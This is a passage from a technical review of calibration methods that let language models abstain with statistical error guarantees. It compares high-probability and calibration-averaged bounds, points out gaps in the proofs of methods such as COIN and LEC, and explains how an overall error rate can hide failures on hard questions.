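This works because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold, one whose true risk exceeds α, only if the first unsafe threshold in the order falsely passes its test. The procedure reaches later thresholds only if that one passes. The order determines which test that is before the data arrive, and its chance of a false pass is at most δ. In the example with four looks, the developer would stop after the first failure, and the chance of a false pass would go back to 4.7%.

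The proof doesn't require selective risk to rise as the threshold loosens. An irregular risk curve can end the search too early, so that the model answers fewer questions than it could, but the guarantee still holds. In the invented example, if all the stricter thresholds passed, the developer would test the threshold with 54 errors at the 0.05 level instead of 0.0005, and certify it.

The strictest thresholds accept very few answers, and a threshold that accepts fewer than 29 cannot pass a 10% target at δ = 5%, so a search that starts there stops at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several preset points and dividing δ among them. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this variant for language models because thresholds near the confident end have too little data.

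Balaji takes the candidate thresholds from separate training data and starts the search at a single point further along, where the expected number of accepted answers is well above the minimum. On the 21 combinations of model and score, with a target of three quarters of the base risk, this method found a threshold for 28% of calibration sets, compared with 10% for a union bound over at most 20 positions. The average answer rate was 16%, compared with 5% for the union bound, counting a calibration set without a threshold as zero.

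Kotte instead starts at the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration answers. This starting point depends on the calibration scores, which leaves a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that, given the scores, the accepted errors are draws from a single distribution, but an answer's chance of error generally varies with its score. Choosing the starting point without the calibration data avoids the problem. Kotte also reports that an earlier version of the code searched the whole grid without stopping at the first failure, and that all the published results come from the corrected version.

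### COIN, and Dong and Shinnou's method

Two recent methods apply confidence bounds to question answering with language models, but neither paper fully justifies its choice of threshold. The first is *COIN*, in which Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) compute a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound at each threshold. They argue that searching over thresholds requires no correction because selective risk typically rises as the threshold loosens.

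Their formula takes the loosest threshold for which the bound meets the target both there and at every stricter threshold. This is equivalent to stopping at the first failure, and it is valid. However, at their δ of 5%, a threshold that accepts only one calibration answer has an upper bound of at least 95%, so the formula certifies nothing useful unless dozens of answers tie for the lowest score. Elsewhere, they describe the rule as taking the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target, without checking the stricter ones. A rising risk curve doesn't justify that version. In the example with four looks, the chance of a false pass doubles even though risk never falls as the threshold loosens.

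Wang and colleagues tested five language models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and TriviaQA. Averaged over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves, error rates stayed below the targets. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and a target of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the model's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than the batch method of conformal alignment. At a target of 19%, it kept all of them. But the model's error rate levels off at about 16.5% when the target is loose, which suggests that this is its error rate when it answers every question. If so, a 19% target requires no abstention, and a 15% target requires little.

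In their CommonsenseQA results, the Hoeffding version often kept more correct answers than the Clopper–Pearson version, by 13 points for Vicuna-13B at a 25% target. This seems odd because Hoeffding is the looser bound and can't certify more thresholds on the same data. The scoring rule probably explains it. A split got zero credit if its error rate on the test half exceeded the target, and Clopper–Pearson gets closer to the target, so it exceeds the target more often on a finite test set.

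Dong and Shinnou use the same two bounds, and their main theorem is sound for independent draws. It requires a preset grid of $K$ thresholds, each tested at $\delta/K$. Their printed algorithm instead tests every observed calibration score as a threshold at the full $\delta$ and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but the algorithm never stops at a failure, so the proof for fixed-sequence testing doesn't cover it. They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, scanning the observed scores would need another data split or a further correction.

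They ran seven models on the same two datasets with semantic entropy as the score, again over 100 random splits. The table shows results for two of the models on CommonsenseQA.

| Model and base risk | Target | Bound | Splits with no threshold | Questions answered | Wrong, out of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, 16.8% | 5% | Hoeffding | 19 | 44.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 16.8% | 5% | Clopper–Pearson | 0 | 66.1% | 4.4% |
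| Qwen2.5-14B, 16.8% | 10% | Hoeffding | 0 | 83.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 16.8% | 10% | Clopper–Pearson | 0 | 86.5% | 9.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, 34.7% | 5% | Hoeffding | 100 | – | – |
| Vicuna-13B, 34.7% | 5% | Clopper–Pearson | 86 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, 34.7% | 10% | Hoeffding | 100 | – | – |
| Vicuna-13B, 34.7% | 10% | Clopper–Pearson | 0 | 13.2% | 7.1% |

The choice of bound matters most for strict targets. For Qwen2.5-14B, using Clopper–Pearson instead of Hoeffding raised the answer rate by about 21 percentage points at the 5% target and by 3 at the 10% target. For the weaker Vicuna-13B, the Hoeffding version never found a threshold at either target.

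These averages can't show whether the algorithm's shortcut pushed the failure rate above δ, because that requires knowing the share of splits whose true risk exceeded the target. A simulation by Balaji suggests that the harm may often be small. It used a similar shortcut, which started at the first position that passed and kept testing at full δ until one failed. In eight settings with known risk, the threshold was unsafe for 3% to 8% of calibration sets, within the 10% allowed. When the score is informative, unsafe thresholds tend to have so many errors that they fail the test. However, the simulation covers only those eight settings, and the shortcut has not been proven to keep the failure rate within δ.

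### What the high-probability guarantee means

With either repair, the guarantee for the chosen threshold $\hat t$ is

$$P(\hat t \text{ exists and } R(\hat t) > \alpha) \le \delta.$$

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. If δ is 5% and many developers each follow the procedure with a calibration set they collected themselves, at most about 5% of them will get a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target. For any one developer, the true risk is fixed but unknown, and is either within the target or above it.

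This formula counts it as a success when the procedure finds no threshold. The guarantee can therefore hold even if most of the thresholds developers obtain are unsafe. Balaji shows that if the procedure finds a threshold with probability $q$, the probability that a threshold it finds is unsafe can be as high as $\min(1, \delta/q)$. In one simulation, with 78 calibration problems, a base risk of 22% and a target of 11%, the union-bound procedure found a threshold for only 0.4% of calibration sets. Of those thresholds, 69% were unsafe, although the overall failure rate was about 0.25%, far below the $\delta$ of 10%. The typical excess over the target risk was small, about a tenth of the target.

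Vicuna-13B's results at the 5% target look similar. Only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the average error rate on the test questions was 5.5%. Part of the excess over 5% may be noise, since the system answered so few questions. But a developer who only just obtains a threshold after several failed attempts has reason to distrust it. Each attempt with a new calibration set also needs its own share of δ.

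The bound applies to the true risk, not to the errors in a particular batch of answers. If the true risk is exactly 10%, a user who reads 100 answers has a 42% chance of seeing more than 10 errors.

Finally, the guarantee does not limit the risk of thresholds that miss the target. In the worst case, a share δ of calibration sets leads to a system that is always wrong when it answers. The risk averaged over calibration sets could then be as high as $\alpha + \delta(1-\alpha)$, or 14.5% for a target of 10% and δ of 5%. Methods based on linear expectation constraints bound that average directly, but they do not provide a high-probability guarantee for the particular threshold the developer has.

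## Guarantees that hold only on average over calibration sets

Suppose the counts in the invented example are the true rates. The developer's threshold then answers 80% of questions and gets 6.75% of those answers wrong, while a system that answers everything gets 16% wrong. Now imagine many developers who each collect their own calibration set and apply the same calibration rule with a target of 10%. For 70% of them, the rule returns this threshold. For the other 30%, it returns one so loose that the system answers every question. If we pool the answers from all their systems, the share of wrong answers is

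$$\frac{0.7 \times 5.4\% + 0.3 \times 16\%}{0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 100\%} = \frac{8.58\%}{86\%} \approx 9.98\%.$$

The pooled error rate is just within the target, even though three in ten developers have a system that gets 16% of its answers wrong.

A bound on this pooled rate is a calibration-averaged guarantee. Let $S$ be 1 if the system accepts its answer to a new question and 0 if it abstains, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote an average over calibration sets and new questions together. The guarantee is

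$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[E \cdot S]}{\mathbb{E}[S]} \le \alpha.$$

Systems that answer more questions have more weight in this ratio. A threshold that accepts 1% of questions barely changes it, even if most of those answers are wrong, and a calibration set that leads to full abstention doesn't change it at all. In this example, 30% of calibration sets yield an unsafe threshold, so a high-probability guarantee with δ of 5% would not hold.

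### The linear constraint and LEC's rule

A calibration-averaged guarantee needs no margin for bad luck in a particular calibration set, so in principle the system can answer more questions. This is the appeal of LEC, short for linear expectation constraints. Wang and colleagues start by multiplying the inequality above by its denominator, which is positive if the system ever answers, and moving everything to one side:

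$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[E \cdot S]}{\mathbb{E}[S]} \le \alpha \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{E}[(E-\alpha)\,S] \le 0.$$

The ratio has become a single average, which a developer can estimate with a sum over the calibration set. The rule works as follows:

1. The developer ranks the calibration questions from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest.
2. Going down the ranking, they keep a running total, subtracting α for each correct answer and adding $1-\alpha$ for each wrong one.
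3. They set the threshold at the last score where the total is −1 or lower. If the total never gets that low, the system abstains on every question.

LEC requires the number of accepted errors plus one to be at most α times the number of accepted answers. With 800 accepted answers and a 10% target, it allows 79 errors. The Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 5% allows only 65, even for a threshold fixed in advance. LEC can also accept a threshold with only 10 error-free answers, while Clopper–Pearson needs 29.

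Wang and colleagues tested eight language models on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, using 500 random splits into calibration and test halves. The average error rate came very close to the target; for OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, it was 4.97% with a target of 5%. LEC also kept more correct answers than the methods based on confidence bounds. With Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA and a 5% target, LEC kept 72% of the model's correct answers, compared with 62% for Clopper–Pearson. The Hoeffding version yielded no threshold in that setting.

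### The step that fails in LEC's proof

The running total can drop to −1, climb back and drop again further down the ranking. LEC takes the last score that qualifies. This is a non-monotone loss, which conformal risk control doesn't cover, and LEC's published proof doesn't solve the problem.

The proof must show that the expected value of $(E-\alpha)S$ for a new question is at most zero. It equates this value with the expected average of $(E-\alpha)S$ over all $n+1$ questions (the $n$ calibration questions and the new one) at the chosen threshold. The calibration questions contribute at most −1 to the sum and the new question at most $1-\alpha$, so the average would be negative, which would complete the proof.

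But the two quantities aren't equal. Although the $n+1$ questions are exchangeable, the developer used only $n$ of them to choose a threshold where their total loss was low. The new question didn't affect that choice, so its expected loss can be higher.

Conformal risk control solves the same difficulty by assuming that the loss is monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never raises it. The proof uses a hypothetical threshold computed from all $n+1$ questions, for which the equality does hold. The real threshold is always at least as strict as this one because its calculation allows for one extra question. By monotonicity, the new question's loss is therefore no higher at the real threshold than at the hypothetical one. This argument fails for LEC's loss because a stricter threshold may reject a correct answer, which raises the loss by α.

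The proof also has a smaller gap. When no threshold qualifies and the system abstains on everything, the calibration total is 0, not −1.

*SCOPE* (2026) calibrates when to trust a language model's judgement of which of two answers is better. It equates the same two averages in its proof, so its guarantee is unproved, though not necessarily false.

### A counterexample with 25 calibration questions

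A team that included three of LEC's authors later showed that the rule itself can miss its target. In their paper on stability compensation, Wang and colleagues constructed a population in which scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the score determines whether the answer is right:

| Uncertainty score | Answers in this band | Selective risk with the threshold at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
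| 0 to 0.1 | all right | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | all wrong | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | all right | 17% |
| 0.6 to 1 | all wrong | 50% |

They applied LEC's rule with 25 independent calibration questions and a target of 20%. The rule finds a threshold for 46% of calibration sets. Averaged over all calibration sets, the system answers 26.0% of questions, and 20.8% of the pooled answers are wrong. They calculated these figures in exact fractions by summing over all 3,276 ways in which 25 questions can fall into the four bands.

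The proof's equality fails here because LEC finds a threshold only when the calibration set looks better than the population it came from. A total of −1 over 25 questions is an average of −0.04 per question, but the true average of $(E-\alpha)S$ in this population is at least −0.02 at every threshold.

LEC's theorem rules out any excess, though this one is small, at 0.8 percentage points, and the team examined 33 combinations of population and sample size before choosing a case to verify. LEC's formula, read literally, can also put the threshold at the calibration score after the last one that qualifies, in which case the error rate is 25.0%.

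On real questions, the error rate usually stays within the target or exceeds it only slightly. The team applied LEC's rule to CommonsenseQA, TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with four Qwen models and five target error rates. The error rate, pooled over 100 splits, exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 combinations, by at most about 0.3 percentage points in 18 of them. The other three were all on TriviaQA with a 5% target, where the system answered fewer than 9% of questions and the error rate reached 7.3%.

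### Stability, and the effect of a low answer rate

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, measures the difference that is missing from LEC's proof. The measure compares two average losses over the same $n+1$ questions. The first average uses one threshold computed from all the questions. The second evaluates each question at a threshold recomputed from the other $n$. The rule for computing the threshold is β-stable if the second average exceeds the first by at most β in expectation.

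Each left-out question is related to the threshold computed without it in the same way that a new question is related to the real threshold. So if the full-data threshold has an expected loss of at most the target minus β, the real threshold has an expected loss of at most the target. For conformal risk control with a monotone loss, β is zero, which recovers the original guarantee.

In the four-band population, the full-data threshold has an average loss of −0.0227. Leaving a question out raises the average by 0.0248, to 0.0021, which is slightly above zero.

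For abstention, Angelopoulos proves that

$$\beta \le \frac{2\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of ranks by which the threshold moves when one question is left out. $K$ is small when the error rate climbs steadily through the target. It can be large when the error rate stays just above the target over a long stretch of the ranking, because a single answer can then move the threshold from one end of the stretch to the other.

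A developer can't compute $\mathbb{E}[K]$ without knowing the distribution. Angelopoulos instead estimates β with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the calibration set with replacement and recomputes the thresholds on each. No proof shows that this estimate is large enough for a finite calibration set. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy among accepted predictions was slightly below the desired 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. Learn then Test was more conservative than both of these methods.

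A small β can still leave a large error in selective risk. Write $r = \mathbb{E}[S]$ for the answer rate averaged over calibration sets. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[E \cdot S]}{\mathbb{E}[S]} = \alpha + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(E-\alpha)\,S]}{r}.$$

If a proof shows only that $\mathbb{E}[(E-\alpha)S]$ is at most β, the selective risk can be as high as $\alpha + \beta/r$. A β of one percentage point adds 1.1 points to this bound when the system answers 90% of questions and 5 points when it answers 20%. In LEC's worst result on TriviaQA, the system answered only 2.6% of questions, so an average loss 0.0006 above zero put the error rate 2.3 points over the target.

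Angelopoulos states a bound on selective accuracy in which β is not divided by the answer rate. As Wang and colleagues point out, the identity above doesn't justify this bound.

### A safe starting threshold with a reserve

To restore the target exactly, Wang and colleagues make sure that the system has a reserve large enough to cover the loss from searching. Their method, SC-LEC, comes in two versions. From the same starting threshold, and for targets up to one third, the following version always answers at least as many questions as the other:

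1. On a separate certification set, the developer finds a starting threshold whose selective risk is clearly below the target. Its reserve is its answer rate multiplied by the difference between α and its selective risk. The developer computes a lower confidence bound η on this reserve.
2. Before looking at the final calibration set, they fix a number $h$, the most calibration answers that the search may add beyond the starting threshold.
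3. On the final calibration set, they take the loosest threshold within this window at which LEC's running total is zero or lower. If there is none, the system abstains.

The proof uses the ranking argument again. A new question's score falls among the first $h$ places beyond the starting threshold with probability at most $h/(n+1)$. Even if every answer there were wrong, each would add only $1-\alpha$ to the loss. The expected loss is therefore at most

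$$-\eta(1-q) + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,h}{n+1},$$

where $q$ is an upper bound on the chance that the starting threshold itself fails the check on the calibration set. The developer chooses the largest $h$ that keeps this expression at or below zero.

In the invented example, if the counts were the true rates, the reserve would be 80% × (10% − 6.75%), or 2.6 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration questions, $h$ is 28, so the search could raise the answer rate from 80% to about 83%. In the four-band population, a starting threshold of 0.1 has a reserve of 2 percentage points, and with only 25 calibration questions, not even one answer can be added. The repaired method then gives only the safest 10% of answers, all of them correct.

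The repair is conservative because it sets aside enough of the error allowance for every added answer to be wrong. With Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA and a 20% target, the starting threshold answered 67% of questions, and the search raised this to 78%. Only 7.8% of the answers were wrong, although the added ones had a much higher error rate. But the model's base risk was 16%, so the system could have answered every question and still met the target. On TriviaQA, where this reserve was much smaller, the search raised the same model's answer rate only from 37% to 39%.

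The certification step also fails with probability up to $\delta$. If we average over certification sets as well, the guarantee becomes $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta/r$. With a target $\alpha$ of 20%, $\delta$ of 5% and an answer rate $r$ of 78%, this is about 25%.

### Finite grids and large-sample guarantees

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* keeps the usual rule of conformal risk control and calculates how far it can miss. The developer fixes a grid of $m$ settings in advance and draws $n$ independent calibration questions. For any loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most $\alpha + D$, with

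$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

provided that the most cautious setting on the grid truly meets the target. For 100 settings, $D$ is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration questions and 1.8 points with 10,000. The grid size matters little, since doubling it to 200 settings raises the first figure only to 6.1. The paper also proves that, up to a constant factor, no better bound of this kind is possible for the same rule.

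A developer can remove the excess by aiming for $\alpha - D$ instead of $\alpha$, but the most cautious threshold on the grid must then have a reserve of at least $D$, meaning that its true expected loss is at most $\alpha - D$. This condition is demanding for abstention. Once we add $\alpha$ to LEC's loss so that it lies between 0 and 1, a system that always abstains has a loss of $\alpha$ and therefore no reserve. With 100 thresholds, 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% target, the most cautious threshold would have to answer at least 56% of all questions, even if it made no errors. The threshold in the invented example has a reserve of 2.6 points, which is enough only with about 5,000 calibration questions. If the developer skips the adjustment, selective risk can exceed the target by up to $D/r$.

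Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, prove an asymptotic guarantee instead of one for finite calibration sets. Their rule resembles LEC's, but the running total has to be low enough at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. This excludes a loose threshold that qualifies only because of a lucky run of correct answers. They show that as the calibration set grows, the pooled selective risk ends up at or below α, as long as the answer rate doesn't shrink to zero. They state that the result guarantees nothing definite about a particular calibration set.

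The paper's rule, as stated, seems inconsistent with its reported results. The rule requires a total of about $-(1-\alpha)$, but each correct answer lowers the total by only α. At a target of α = 15%, the strictest threshold can't qualify unless at least six answers tie for the lowest score, and if it fails, every looser threshold fails too. Yet the paper reports answer rates of 43% to 62%, so the experiments probably began the check further down the ranking.

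They also tested their rule without its check on stricter thresholds. This version is almost identical to LEC's rule, but its required total is −0.85 instead of −1. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, they report that it exceeded the target in 65% of splits, compared with 24% to 27% for LEC. The small difference between the rules can't explain such a large gap in results, so their figures should be read with some caution.

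### Choosing a guarantee for one deployment

A developer with one calibration set gets one threshold, and users see only that threshold's errors. Even when the average risk over calibration sets meets the target, the chance that this threshold's true risk exceeds it can be close to one half. Suppose the true selective risk rises smoothly and crosses a 10% target where 800 calibration answers pass. LEC's rule stops where the observed error rate is about 9.9%, and the standard error of that rate is about 1.1 percentage points. The chosen threshold's true risk is then above 10% for roughly 45% of calibration sets, though rarely by more than two points.

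Lin and Dong's results are similar. With a 15% target on CoQA and a set of medical multiple-choice questions, LEC's error rate averaged between 14.5% and 14.8% but exceeded the target in 18% to 27% of splits. The error rate of a rule based on the Clopper–Pearson bound exceeded the target in 1% to 3% of splits.

When the calibration set is small or the risk curve is irregular, the excess can be much larger than two points. A guarantee averaged over calibration sets, with a 10% target, still allows up to half of the pooled answers to come from systems that are wrong at least 20% of the time.

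The average is more useful to a company that calibrates separate systems for hundreds of clients, each on its own data, and bears the cost of all their errors. Some systems will exceed the target and others will stay below it, but the company cares about the total. The same is true of a developer who recalibrates every week on new questions.

Wang and colleagues found that their repaired method usually answered fewer questions than Learn then Test, even though its guarantee is weaker. They ran Learn then Test with exact binomial tests on 20 preset thresholds, dividing δ among them. It answered more questions than the repaired method in 51 of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and target. The repaired method answered more in six, where both methods answered over 99% of questions. In the other three, neither method answered any.

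With Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA and a 20% target, Learn then Test answered 99.9% of questions and the repaired method answered 78%. The count of 51 was the same whether Learn then Test used only the final calibration questions or also used the certification questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Learn then Test may be the better choice for a fixed deployment.

A company that wants a bound on the average can also derive one from a high-probability guarantee. Even if every answer accepted under an unsafe threshold is wrong, the pooled selective risk is at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta/r$, the same bound as for the repaired method. With a target $\alpha$ of 8.8%, $\delta$ of 1% and an average answer rate $r$ of 80%, the bound is just under 10%.

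## How an average error rate hides failures on hard questions

Suppose the developer in the invented example collects a million calibration questions instead of 1,000 and finds the same proportions. They now have a very precise estimate of the selective risk, 6.75%, which is well within the 10% target. But 40% of the system's answers to hard questions are still wrong. The guarantee is correct, but it limits only the average error rate over easy and hard questions together, so more data won't fix this.

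### What the overall rate allows in a single group

Divide the questions into groups so that each question belongs to exactly one. Let $q_g$ be the share of accepted answers that come from group $g$, and $R_g$ the error rate among those answers. The selective risk is then a weighted average:

$$R = \sum_g q_g R_g.$$

In the example, seven eighths of the accepted answers are to easy questions and one eighth are to hard ones, so

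$$R = 0.875 \times 2\% + 0.125 \times 40\% = 1.75\% + 5\% = 6.75\%.$$

No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. If $R \le \alpha$, then $q_g R_g \le \alpha$ for every group, and therefore

$$R_g \le \frac{\alpha}{q_g}.$$

For hard questions, the 10% target gives a limit of 10%/0.125 = 80%. The system would reach this limit if all 700 accepted answers to easy questions were right and 80 of the 100 accepted answers to hard questions were wrong. If the error rate on easy questions stays at 2%, the limit is 66%. Smaller groups have even less protection:

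| Group's share of accepted answers | Highest error rate a 10% target allows | The same, if 2% of all other answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 18% |
| 25% | 40% | 34% |
| 12.5% | 80% | 66% |
| 10% | 100% | 82% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |

These shares are of accepted answers, so they depend on the threshold. Hard questions make up 20% of the questions in the example but only 12.5% of the accepted answers, because the system withholds half of its answers to them. If the system answered everything, a 10% bound on the overall error rate would limit the error rate on hard questions to 50%. Withholding a larger share of hard answers than of easy ones loosens this limit for the hard answers the system still gives.

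Abstention lowers the error rate in both groups here, from 60% to 40% on hard questions and from 5% to 2% on easy ones. But it also increases the ratio of the hard-question error rate to the easy-question error rate from 12 to 20.

### When only the mix of questions changes

The system answers 50% of hard questions and 87.5% of easy ones. It gives a wrong answer to 20% of hard questions and 1.75% of easy ones. If a share $h$ of all questions is hard, the selective risk is

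$$R(h) = \frac{0.2\,h + 0.0175\,(1-h)}{0.5\,h + 0.875\,(1-h)}.$$

With the original 20% of hard questions, the average error rate is 6.75%. It crosses the 10% target when about 32% of questions are hard, and it reaches 15.8% when half are. The model, the score, the threshold and the error rate within each group stay the same throughout. The guarantee no longer applies because the new questions aren't exchangeable with the calibration questions.

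Salem and colleagues tested this effect on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's own uncertainty score. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers from each third, with a target error rate of 10% and δ of 5%, but the test questions were 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. They repeated this 500 times with new random splits and counted how often the overall error rate among accepted answers exceeded 10%.

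This way of defining difficulty is somewhat circular, because a shift towards hard questions is also a shift towards high scores. So a second run of the experiment used a different model's score to decide which questions were hard.

| Model | Over target, same mix | Over target, more hard questions | Over target, more hard questions as defined by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
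| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

The first column is already above 5%. Some of the excess is noise, since each test set had only about 586 questions. The threshold rule also chooses among 100 candidates without dividing δ between them. The increase from the first column to the others is therefore more informative than the absolute figures. Trials that exceeded the target error rate also often did so by only a small amount. For Qwen3-4B, the average error rate under the shifted mix was 9.9%, so many of the trials over the target were probably only just over it.

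Gemma's results differ most between the two definitions of difficulty, probably because it answers so few questions. Without a shift, its threshold accepted only 29% of answers, nearly all from the third of questions with the lowest scores. When Gemma's own scores define difficulty, adding hard questions therefore mostly adds abstentions. When another model defines difficulty, some hard questions can still have low Gemma scores, and Gemma answers those.

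Salem and colleagues also tried a more extreme shift, calibrating only on easy questions and testing only on hard ones. When they used another model to define difficulty, 23.3% of Qwen3-4B's accepted answers were wrong.

The table shows the overall error rate under a changed mix, but it doesn't show how often the system was wrong on hard questions when the mix stayed the same. For that case, Salem and colleagues report a worst-group excess of only 0.001, meaning the worst group's error rate was on average 0.1 percentage points above the target. But this figure seems to treat all of ARC-Challenge as one group, because for a system that answers everything, the reported excess is exactly the overall error rate minus the 10% target. The worst group's error rate is therefore the same as the overall rate.

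A later comparison in the same paper does separate the difficulty groups. With the usual single threshold, the worst group's error rate was above 10% in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix. The range covers trials with and without a shift.

### Confident errors

Let $e_g(u)$ be the probability that an answer is wrong given that its question is in group $g$ and its uncertainty score is $u$. A group's selective risk is the average of $e_g(u)$ over the scores of its accepted answers. This risk can be high because the model is often wrong even when the score is low, because answers with the same score are wrong more often in this group than in others, or because many of the group's accepted answers have scores just below the threshold.

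Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that semantic entropy misses errors a model makes consistently. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports many such errors. For a substantial share of TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-4B's sampled answers all meant the same thing, so semantic entropy was about zero, yet some of these answers were wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy can't separate answers that tie at zero, so even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all of these, with whatever error rate they have.

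Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor with Ministral-8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. With scores based on entropy or likelihood, the error rate among accepted answers stayed above 15% unless the system answered hardly any questions. When they tuned the threshold for a stricter target, the error rate on test questions was well above that target. Part of this gap may come from their scoring convention, which assigns the base risk to a system that abstains on everything.

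They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal representations whether its answer would be correct. Among answers with zero semantic entropy, the classifier often assigned higher risk to the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy did for Qwen3-4B (AUROC of 0.89 against 0.84), but worse for Llama-3.2-3B (0.81 against 0.88). Combining the two scores usually worked better than using semantic entropy alone.

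The models tested had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and error rates were not reported by group. Confident errors don't invalidate a properly calibrated bound. If they push the overall error rate above the target at every threshold, a valid method will usually abstain on every question. The average hides these errors when they are concentrated in a group that makes up a small share of accepted answers.

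Evidence of such concentration predates chat models. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied image and text classifiers on five datasets where the correct label usually occurs with an irrelevant feature. In one set of chest X-rays, most patients with fluid around the lung also have a chest tube or another support device. A classifier can learn to look for the device and then miss patients who have fluid but no device, whose condition may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

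As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group did not always rise. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell because the classifier was more likely to be wrong about this group when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

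To check whether abstention itself was widening the gaps, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a baseline that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but distributed them across groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse than their baselines on the worst group.

Their explanation uses the margin of a prediction, which is the classifier's confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Abstention removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins follow a normal distribution, abstention raises accuracy when the classifier is right about more than half of the group and lowers it when the classifier is right about less than half. Jones and colleagues proved a more general version for certain symmetric distributions. In the invented example, the model gets 60% of hard questions wrong before abstaining, so if the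 margins were normal, abstention would raise the error rate on hard questions.

In one study, abstention improved accuracy in every group when the classifier was about equally accurate across groups to begin with. Getting similar accuracy across groups required a training method that uses group labels, which developers don't always have.

### One score, different error rates

An uncertainty score can rank answers sensibly among easy questions and among hard ones, and still mislead when a single threshold applies to both. Suppose 100 answers have the same score, 90 of them to easy questions with an error rate of 2% and 10 to hard questions with an error rate of 40%. Overall, 5.8% of the answers are wrong. A developer who checks the score against all the answers would correctly conclude that an answer with this score has about a 6% chance of being wrong, even though the chance is 40% when the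 question is hard.

In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) measured how a single cut-off performs on questions of different difficulty. Their system samples several answers to each question, scores them and keeps those whose scores pass the cut-off. It succeeds if at least one kept answer is correct. They tested it on simulated data and on real questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), which Llama-3-8B answered. The last column of the table shows the group with the lowest success rate.

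| Questions | Target | Success rate, all questions | Success rate, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% |

The overall rate was almost exactly on target each time, while the worst group was 15 to 33 percentage points below target. The system fails when it samples no correct answer or rejects every correct answer it sampled, so these rates don't measure errors among accepted answers. Ye and colleagues correct the gap with thresholds that depend on the question and are looser for hard questions, so that more correct answers pass. An abstaining system with a risk target would usually need a stricter threshold for hard questions. Their results are good evidence that the scores of correct answers depend on difficulty, but they don't show how often the answers users receive to hard questions are wrong.

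Similar gaps appear between classes of images. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) concerns software that checks photographs of faces against international standards. A standard conformal method with a single cut-off met its overall target of 90%, but its prediction sets contained the right label for only 82% of the minority of photographs that broke the rules.

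*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) is closer to abstention because its method approves some predictions and not others. The method quickly tests whether an image classifier's prediction is robust, meaning that small changes to the image would not alter it. It makes an error when it approves a prediction that isn't robust. The method guarantees that the average rate of these errors stays within a permitted limit, but on CIFAR-10 four of the ten classes exceeded that limit. Trucks had the highest error rate, at up to 3.5%.

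### Answers just inside the threshold

Even if there were only one group of questions, the last answers to pass the threshold would usually be worse than the average. Joint risk is the answer rate π multiplied by the selective risk $R$. If the developer loosens the threshold slightly, the error rate among the newly accepted answers is the derivative of this product:

$$\frac{d(\pi R)}{d\pi} = R + \pi \frac{dR}{d\pi}.$$

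Whenever the selective risk $R$ rises as the threshold is loosened, the error rate among answers at the threshold is higher than $R$. Calibration methods usually look for the loosest threshold that meets the target α, so they tend to stop where selective risk is rising towards α. If it has reached α at that point, the answers at the threshold are wrong more often than the target allows.

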